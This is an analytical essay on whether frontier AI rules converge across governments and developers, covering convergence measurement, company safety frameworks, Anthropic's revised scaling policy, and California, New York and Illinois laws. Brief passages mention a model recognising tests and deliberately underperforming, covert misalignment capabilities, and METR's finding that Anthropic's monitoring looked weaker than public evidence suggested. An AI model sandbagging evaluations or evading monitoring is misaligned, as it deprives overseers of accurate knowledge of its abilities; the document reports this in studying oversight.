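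The contest also needs an authority that can impose the result. Congress could do this within the United States and the EU could do it among its members, but no authority could do it across both. Callander and Harstad show that payments could replace the authority. If a district that copies a policy has to pay the district that tried it first, a payment of the right size produces the best joint outcome. Governments do not pay each other for AI laws, but being copied may bring prestige, influence and lower costs for their own companies. Governments that value these benefits have a reason to write rules that others can use, as Bommasani and colleagues urged California to do. Governments therefore seem less likely to make their AI rules deliberately unattractive than to wait.

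## What policy convergence is and how it is measured

If governments wait and then copy one another, their rules should grow more alike. Political scientists have studied this process, called policy convergence, since the 1960s. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines it as the growing similarity of policies over time. Researchers who apply this definition to the same data can still disagree about whether convergence has happened.

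### Degree, direction and scope

Holzinger and Knill measure three aspects of convergence. Degree is how much more similar policies have become, which they measure by the fall in the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical country's policy is from the average). Direction is whether that average has become stricter or laxer. Scope is the number of countries and policies that are converging.

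Unemployment benefits show why the degree and direction of convergence need separate measures. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, looks at the share of lost wages that benefits replaced in 18 rich countries. Between 1980 and 2000, the standard deviation of this share fell from 19.1 to 12.8 percentage points, while the average hardly moved. Italy, which had paid very little, became more generous, and Sweden and Denmark became less so. If instead every country tightened a rule by the same amount, the average would move but the countries would be no more alike. A race to the bottom requires both a smaller spread and a laxer average.

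Measuring the direction of convergence also requires agreement on what counts as stricter. This is easy for compute thresholds, since a lower threshold covers more models. It is much harder when governments use different instruments, and Holzinger and Knill think it rarely makes sense to rank one instrument as stricter than another. For example, it is hard to say whether a duty to publish a safety framework is stricter than a rule that makes developers liable for harm.

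### Wording, duties and results

Holzinger and Knill compare the policies that governments adopt rather than the results, which many other things also affect. They warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of implementing it. Two countries could pass the same rule on reporting AI incidents, but only one might hire people to read the reports. Results can also converge while laws remain different, for instance if developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

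Governments can also use the same wording without taking on the same duties. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 68 include ethical use of AI as a principle, but only 23 include human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Agreeing on ethics therefore appears to commit a government to very little. However, a strategy is a plan, and a country may still pass legislation that its strategy hardly mentions.

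*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer 2008), a study of pollution rules, separates three levels of similarity: whether both countries have a policy on a problem, whether they use the same instrument, and whether they set it at the same value. In AI, two governments might both regulate catastrophic risk, both require safety frameworks to do so, and both set the threshold for that requirement at 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who checks only the first level will usually find more convergence than someone who checks all three.

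### A worked example with compute thresholds

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. The exponents differ by 1, which means California's threshold is ten times as large as the EU's. The average of the exponents is 25.5, and each is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.50.

Now suppose that eight more states adopt California's number, so that nine states are at 26 and the EU is still at 25. The average becomes 25.9. The EU is 0.9 below it and each state is 0.1 above it, so the standard deviation is

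√(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = √0.09 = 0.30

The standard deviation has fallen by 40%, but the gap between the EU and the states is unchanged. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still above the EU's threshold and below every state's. The nine states have formed a convergence club, a group whose policies become more similar to each other but remain different from everyone else's.

The average is misleading too. No state has relaxed its rules, and eight states that had no threshold now have one, yet the average has risen from 25.5 to 25.9, which suggests laxer rules. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) found the same effect in limits on bacteria in bathing water. The average limit rose from 1,000 per 100 millilitres in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000. Only two countries had relaxed an existing limit, and much of the rise came from countries that set their first limit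 at a higher number.

One remedy is to follow only the jurisdictions that had a rule at the start. In the example these are the EU and California, and their standard deviation stays at 0.50. Holzinger prefers to compare every jurisdiction with every other. The EU and nine states make 45 pairs. If a pair scores 1 when both have the same threshold and 0 otherwise, the average score rises from 0 to 0.80, because the 36 pairs of states now match. The nine pairs that include the EU still score 0. The individual pairs show that all of the convergence happened among the states, whereas the average alone would again suggest that it was broad.

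Researchers also have to decide how to score two governments that both lack a policy. In Holzinger's environmental data, similarity rises from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.65 in 2000 if such pairs count as different, but falls from 0.82 to 0.74 if they count as alike. She prefers to count them as different because countries were adopting more and more of the same policies. The choice matters for AI because until recently almost no government had a law on frontier models.

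A standard deviation can also hide convergence. Pluemper and Schneider (2009), in *The analysis of policy convergence*, note that about as many studies reject convergence as support it, and they trace part of the confusion to measures based on variance. Their point about clubs, as Gilardi explains it, is that the overall spread can grow while the members of each group become more alike, if the two groups are far enough apart. Suppose four countries have thresholds at 24, 25, 26 and 27. The country at 25 moves to 24, and the one at 26 moves to 27. Each country now has the same threshold as one other, but the standard deviation has risen from 1.12 to 1.50.

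The choice of countries can also reverse a result. Holzinger compared limits on sulphur in gas oil across 17 countries by dividing the standard deviation by the average. Between 1990 and 2000, this figure rose from 0.77 to 0.98, which indicates divergence. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Comparisons of frontier AI laws usually involve far fewer than 17 jurisdictions, so a single unusual one could affect the result even more.

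### Five ways that policies become alike

Holzinger and Knill distinguish five mechanisms, of which only one includes learning.

**Imposition** occurs when a more powerful government or institution makes a country adopt a policy. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for instance, have lent money to poorer countries on condition that they change their economic policies.

**International harmonisation** occurs when countries comply with a common rule that binds them under international or EU law. This is why EU members have the same limits on car exhaust. They helped to negotiate the rule, unlike a country that has a policy imposed on it.

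**Regulatory competition** works through markets. Steelmakers might complain that expensive filters put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, and their government might relax its pollution limits in response. Holzinger and Knill expect this downward pressure on rules about how companies make things. Rules about the product itself can become stricter, because a government can keep products that fail its standard out of its market. When California tightened its car emission standards, most other states soon followed to avoid losing the Californian market. The AI Act resembles a product rule because it covers any model on the EU market.

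**Transnational communication** can lead to convergence through information alone. Hungary copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in industrial wastewater although no EU rule required it. Holzinger and Knill include several processes under this heading. A government may study another's results (lesson-drawing), or experts from several countries may work out a solution together. A government may also copy a popular policy to conform, or adopt one that an international organisation recommends. The optimistic argument about AI rules depends mainly on lesson-drawing. But a government that studies its neighbour's law carefully may decide not to adopt it, so learning does not guarantee convergence.

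In **independent problem-solving**, governments respond to the same problem without contact, just as people open umbrellas at the same moment because it is raining. Holzinger and Knill add that some people will put on a hat or look for shelter instead. Independent responses can therefore explain why many governments act on a shared problem, but not why their laws match in detail, unless the countries were already very similar.

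Later researchers often list four mechanisms: learning, competition, emulation and coercion. *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) describes these as widely accepted but criticises the list. All four describe how one government's policies influence another's, so the list excludes independent responses.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Two identical laws could result from any of the five mechanisms, so researchers need evidence of how each law came about. The table draws partly on Holzinger and Knill's predictions.

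| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imposition | A threat or a conditional offer came before the law, and the law matches what the stronger party demanded |
| International harmonisation | A binding common rule came first, and its members converged more than non-members |
| Regulatory competition | Governments responded to rivals' rules or to companies' threats, mostly where rules affect costs and trade is heavy |
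| Transnational communication | Officials met, cited each other's laws or copied text, with no legal or market pressure to do so |
| Independent problem-solving | Governments facing the same problem acted without contact, and their laws are alike only in outline |

Copied text is the easiest of these to find. Gilardi describes how Venezuela took its blacklist of tax havens from Mexican legislation. The Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution, and it listed Venezuela as a tax haven because the Mexican list had. Such copying is excellent evidence that drafters used another country's law, but not that they learned from how it worked there.

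Learning is harder to show. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) reviews 114 studies and argues that a valid measure of learning must include information on whether the policy succeeded elsewhere. In one such study, which Gilardi gives as an example, US states were more likely to copy another state's policy on health insurance for poor children if that state had managed to insure more of them. A comparable study of AI laws would need a measure of their success, and hardly any such measures exist yet.

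Policies may also be similar because the vocabulary for describing AI is limited. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) raises this possibility for the public lists that governments keep of the AI systems they use. Compute thresholds may be another example. Engineers already count training compute in powers of ten, so two legislatures could easily choose the same round number without any contact.

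### Forty environmental policies over thirty years

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer tested three of the mechanisms using data on 40 environmental policies, ranging from limits on lead in petrol to recycling targets. The data covered 24 countries (21 in Europe, plus the United States, Japan and Mexico) in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Experts on each country completed a questionnaire, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases.

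In 1970 the average policy was in force in 11% of the countries, and by 2000 it was in force in 78%. Over the same period, the average similarity between countries, scored from 0 to 1 across all 276 pairs, rose from 0.04 to 0.56. In 2000 the average score was 0.65 for having a policy at all, 0.61 for using the same instrument, and only 0.33 for setting it at the same value. The rules also became much stricter over the thirty years.

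The researchers then used regressions to find which pairs had converged most in each decade. Harmonisation had a clear effect. Pairs of EU members converged more than other pairs, and so did pairs that joined the same international institutions, especially institutions with strong powers to bind their members. Communication, measured by countries' shared membership of international institutions and how long they had shared it, mattered about as much. It made countries more likely to have the same policies but did not bring the exact values closer. Regulatory competition, measured by trade and economic openness, had no clear effect.

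The finding on communication is the least secure. Maggetti and Gilardi object in general to using joint membership as a measure because it does not show what the members did together. Officials who meet regularly may learn from each other's results, or they may come to regard certain policies as normal. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these processes.

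The study is encouraging for anyone who fears that governments will compete to have the weakest AI rules, since it found no race to the bottom in a field where strict rules cost companies money. But it does not show that competition is harmless. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that countries may have anticipated a race to the bottom and agreed on common rules to prevent it. They also caution against applying their results to other fields, and mention that competition does drive tax policy. Because they studied laws and not enforcement, they could not rule out that some countries passed strict standards and then failed to enforce them.

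Since the EU and the United States have no common authority, communication may matter more for AI than harmonisation. If communication works as it did for pollution, governments will adopt the same kinds of duty but with different numerical thresholds. The American and European compute thresholds fit this pattern, although one pair is weak evidence.

Environmental policies converged slowly at first. Their average similarity rose by only 0.10 in the 1970s, compared with 0.27 in the 1990s. The first frontier AI laws are only a few years old, so large differences between them today do not show that they will fail to converge.

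## How competing AI developers write their own safety rules

Developers' safety frameworks are older than the frontier AI laws and change often, so they give researchers a longer history in which to look for convergence. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google issued four editions of its framework in 23 months. The companies also read each other's documents. A footnote in Google's latest edition lists OpenAI's framework and two Anthropic documents as peers, as Rijo reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Separate experiments should be most likely to produce better common rules here, because a dozen companies face the same risks and publish their rules.

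### From a named risk to a decision

A safety framework bases the precautions a developer must take on what its model can do. The developer first names a risk, such as biological weapons, and works out how a model could contribute to it. For example, a student might use a chatbot to make a known pathogen, or a well-funded group might use one to design a new pathogen. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which such a scenario becomes realistic, and runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached it.

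A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its main thresholds, to catch a model that might cross the main one before the next scheduled assessment. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat scenarios, assessments against two levels of capability, and tests by outside organisations. It also discusses the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do.

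Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide internally whether their safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides after advice from a group of internal safety leaders. At Google, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

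### Three thresholds for biological weapons

The frameworks that applied in late 2026 differ in age. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but still used it in September, in *Path to Astra*, to rate a new model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

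All three companies set two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | The model helps actors with low to medium resources to do significant but not severe harm |
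| Higher level | The model can replace scarce world-class specialists in developing a novel weapon | The model helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production cycle without human involvement | The model helps the same actors to do severe harm |
| Baseline for measuring the help | The best AI models of 2023 (higher level only) | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
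| Response at the higher level | Extend current protections to more uses, and share likely threats with policymakers | Halt development until safeguards meet a stricter standard | Approve a safety case before release, and secure the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower biological threshold at helping novices with known weapons and their higher one at helping experts with new weapons. Google's two thresholds involve the same attackers and differ in how much harm those attackers could do, so its higher threshold is closest to the other companies' lower one. A report that two companies' models had both reached "the higher biological threshold" could therefore mislead readers into thinking the models were equally dangerous.

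The baselines also differ, but all of them are set in the past or exclude AI. This is useful because if a developer compared its model with whatever people could already use in 2026, a rival's careless release would make the model's own contribution look small.

Other developers' safety rules use the same elements. Meta starts from threat scenarios, separates high-skill from low-skill attackers, and sets its thresholds by how much a model would help them. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. On the three levels that Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer used to compare pollution rules, these developers agree on the policy and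 largely on the instrument, but not on the threshold values.

Anthropic and Google have moved in opposite directions, both defensible, on protecting model weights from theft by insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its main security standard must stop. It reasoned that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from a stolen model. In April 2026 Google raised the level of security it recommends for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, partly to protect against insiders.

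### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a score, quotations and reasons for each developer on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

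A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve companies already had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (setting limits and measuring against them) | 17% | 39% |

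Companies differ most on governance, probably because they can borrow practices from other industries. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The best practices are weakest in analysis, where every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed.

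The low percentages partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria follow a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. The nuclear industry had decades to develop practices that AI companies are inventing now. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, and did so before Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in 2026.

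The difference between the typical framework's 18% and the combined framework's 54% depends less on the standard. If developers quickly copied each other's best practices, the two scores would be much closer, but most good practices seem to have stayed with one or two companies. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification.

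### Copying good practice or matching bad practice

There are two accounts of how competition affects developers' safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the hopeful one the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

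On the pessimistic account, safeguards take time and money, so each developer keeps only those that its rivals match. Amodei accepts that this pressure is "very real" and presents the Race to the Top as a way to counter it.

Both accounts can be true, but of different practices. Recruits can only reward what they can see. Rivals have good reason to copy a published framework, a named safety officer or a bug bounty, because these are visible and fairly inexpensive. A three-month delay is visible but very expensive, and good internal monitoring is expensive and hard to see from outside. Competition for trust should therefore make frameworks similar in structure sooner than it makes models equally safe, which fits the comparison of biological thresholds. A common pledge also played a part, since many of the twelve developers published their frameworks after the May 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic,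 OpenAI and Google had already published theirs.

The frameworks themselves contain some evidence for the pessimistic account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connects the change to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

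The condition about not adding to the risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, one unguarded model would raise it to 3%, and two would raise it to 3.2%, because attackers need only one. If a rival has released its model, the second developer adds just 0.2 percentage points. But if each developer expects the other to release, both can say their own model adds almost nothing, even though the two models together more than triple the risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

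Under its current policy, if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. This clause makes the Race to the Top a written rule, but Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to add such a safeguard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This used to be the strongest commitment in any of these documents. It required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, whatever its rivals did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

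On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two sets of measures. The first contains what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets differ greatly on novel biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers secure their model weights to roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, enough to resist attackers with far more resources than ordinary criminals. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses.

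Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues on technical grounds that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, because nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and protections those models will need.

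Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary.

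Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards or will not disclose them, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is probably the most likely case, and also the one where a delay would hurt the company most.

The change drew criticism well beyond Anthropic's usual opponents. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by Max Tegmark, published a statement condemning the company, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners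 sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop the others. But every developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody pauses first. The decision also conflicts somewhat with the Race to the Top, in which demanding promises from a leading company were meant to encourage rivals to raise their standards. Anthropic withdrew such a promise before any rival had forced it to.

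In exchange, Anthropic became somewhat more open. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it believes the industry as a whole is creating high risk but goes ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must say so and explain how it compares itself with competitors. The board and the Trust must approve the report when that argument plays a major role in the decision.

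Anthropic still holds models back. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the view that Anthropic will always match the least careful developer. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so rivals can rely on a pause less than on a promise.

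### What outsiders can learn

A company can use its own framework as an experiment, revising its rules after seeing how they work. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic decided that testing every three months had rushed the work, and changed the interval to six months. A sceptic could call the longer interval a relaxation of the rule, which is why Stelling and colleagues want every developer to publish its changes with reasons, as Anthropic did here.

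Some results might also be useful to rivals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build a system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, who are rewarded for finding them. In October 2026 it reported success, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. Other developers could try the same method, although Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself.

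It is harder to learn whether a framework keeps a company's models safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report includes a review of its argument written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

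In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

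If the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, as METR's explanation suggests, the risk would have been low even under a worse framework. The low risk is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work, and a rival that copied them for that reason would be adopting measures not yet tested on models capable of causing a catastrophe.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Governments and rivals who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of failed monitoring could help an attacker. But the case suggests that outsiders can't learn from a company's experience without a reviewer who has privileged access.

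Outside reviews of developers' risk reports are still rare. Anthropic calls its use of them an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the job. The company requires one when a report covers a highly capable model and redactions leave readers unable to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like except confidential information.

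### Asking governments to bind everyone

If each developer weakens its safety rules because others might weaken theirs, a government could remove that incentive by imposing rules on all of them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research.

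In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. OpenAI has since asked governments for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on them to change companies' incentives so that safety can keep pace with capabilities.

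On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to block risky training. Under the limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

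Anthropic also expects common rules to make some precautions cheaper, because developers under a credible regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. It wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence for safety, so that governments do not start undercutting each other in place of companies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to benefit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic's earlier proposals had prompted the same suspicion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make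 AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's latest proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

Anthropic's June plan for legislation (2026) would cover only models capable of catastrophic harm, and would use revenue and spending thresholds to aim the duties at very large developers. This answers part of the criticism of developer-written rules, since start-ups could not easily complain that the rules would crush them. Anthropic has also accepted embedded evaluators and paused releases, although no law required it to take on these burdens.

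A large rival just behind Anthropic has a better complaint. A waiting period would delay the leader first, but the followers would also have to wait when they reached the same point, so the order of the race might not change. Support from OpenAI and Musk makes it less likely that the rules would benefit Anthropic alone, but they could still favour today's large developers as a group. The staff letter is harder to explain as a commercial strategy, though many AI employees own shares in their companies. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce risk, so legislators would have to judge each duty by its effects.

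Congress has passed no such law, and Trump has dismissed calls for one. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

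## What frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union share

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all expect the largest developers to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Long passages of the three state laws are identical. The EU's rules follow a similar outline but cover more models and more kinds of harm.

### California's two bills

S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was in some ways stricter than anything now in force in the United States or the European Union. According to CSIS, it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. It would also have covered fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) above 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to completely shut down a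 model and its copies. The bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that run computing clusters, which would have had to check who their customers were.

The strictest proposal for frontier models in 2024 was a California bill. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. It included a shutdown power and duties for compute providers, which the legislators who negotiated the EU's AI Act never considered.

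Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its only provision addressing his objection requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The burden SB 1047 would have placed on developers probably mattered more to his decision than the veto message suggested.

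SB 53 became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. In the summer of 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a requirement for annual audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement. The committee's later analysis lists the removal among several changes meant to satisfy opponents. Another change raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

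The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, such as how they set capability thresholds, secure unreleased model weights and manage risks from their own use of a model. The law lets each developer decide most of what its framework says, but it makes these formerly voluntary promises legally binding. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

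This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company breaks the law if it commits to a demanding test and doesn't follow through, but not if it never mentioned the test. Developers can also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the kind of change the law allows.

SB 53 kept protections for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. This is one safeguard that does not depend on the company's own promises.

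### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version was much stricter than the final law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, it banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill defined large developers by how much they spent on computing power. CSIS notes that it also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

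Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after she and legislative leaders agreed to rewrite most of it to match California's law. The rewritten text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, does not prohibit deployment, require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. It cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent and adopts California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk.

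New York's legislators did win some concessions. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators instead got 72 hours from when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also secured a new office, funded by developers' fees, to enforce the law, according to the sponsor's statement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office can write further rules, and large developers must file a statement with it naming their main owners.

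New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York's wording sounds stricter, but how much it matters won't be clear until the office or a court applies it.

This is convergence in Holzinger and Knill's sense, because New York's rules moved towards California's over time. The direction of convergence depends on the starting point, since New York's rules are laxer than the bill of June 2025 but stricter than the law at the start of that year, when the state had no rules for frontier models.

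### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's almost word for word. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline and ownership statement, and whistleblower protections like California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template.

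Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, a requirement the other two states had considered and dropped. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors can read unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to do so on its premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

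As METR points out, these audits check whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates their scope by calling them "safety audits". A company with a weak framework could pass easily. The audit should still expose a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it. In California or New York, outsiders might learn this only from a whistleblower.

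The effect of Illinois's audit requirement will be hard to measure, even though the state's law is otherwise nearly the same as those of California and New York. The same few companies operate in all three states, so researchers would have to compare each company's behaviour before and after 2028, when much else will have changed too. California and New York will be able to read the published audit reports without requiring audits themselves, which is the kind of free-riding that Callander and Harstad model.

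### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

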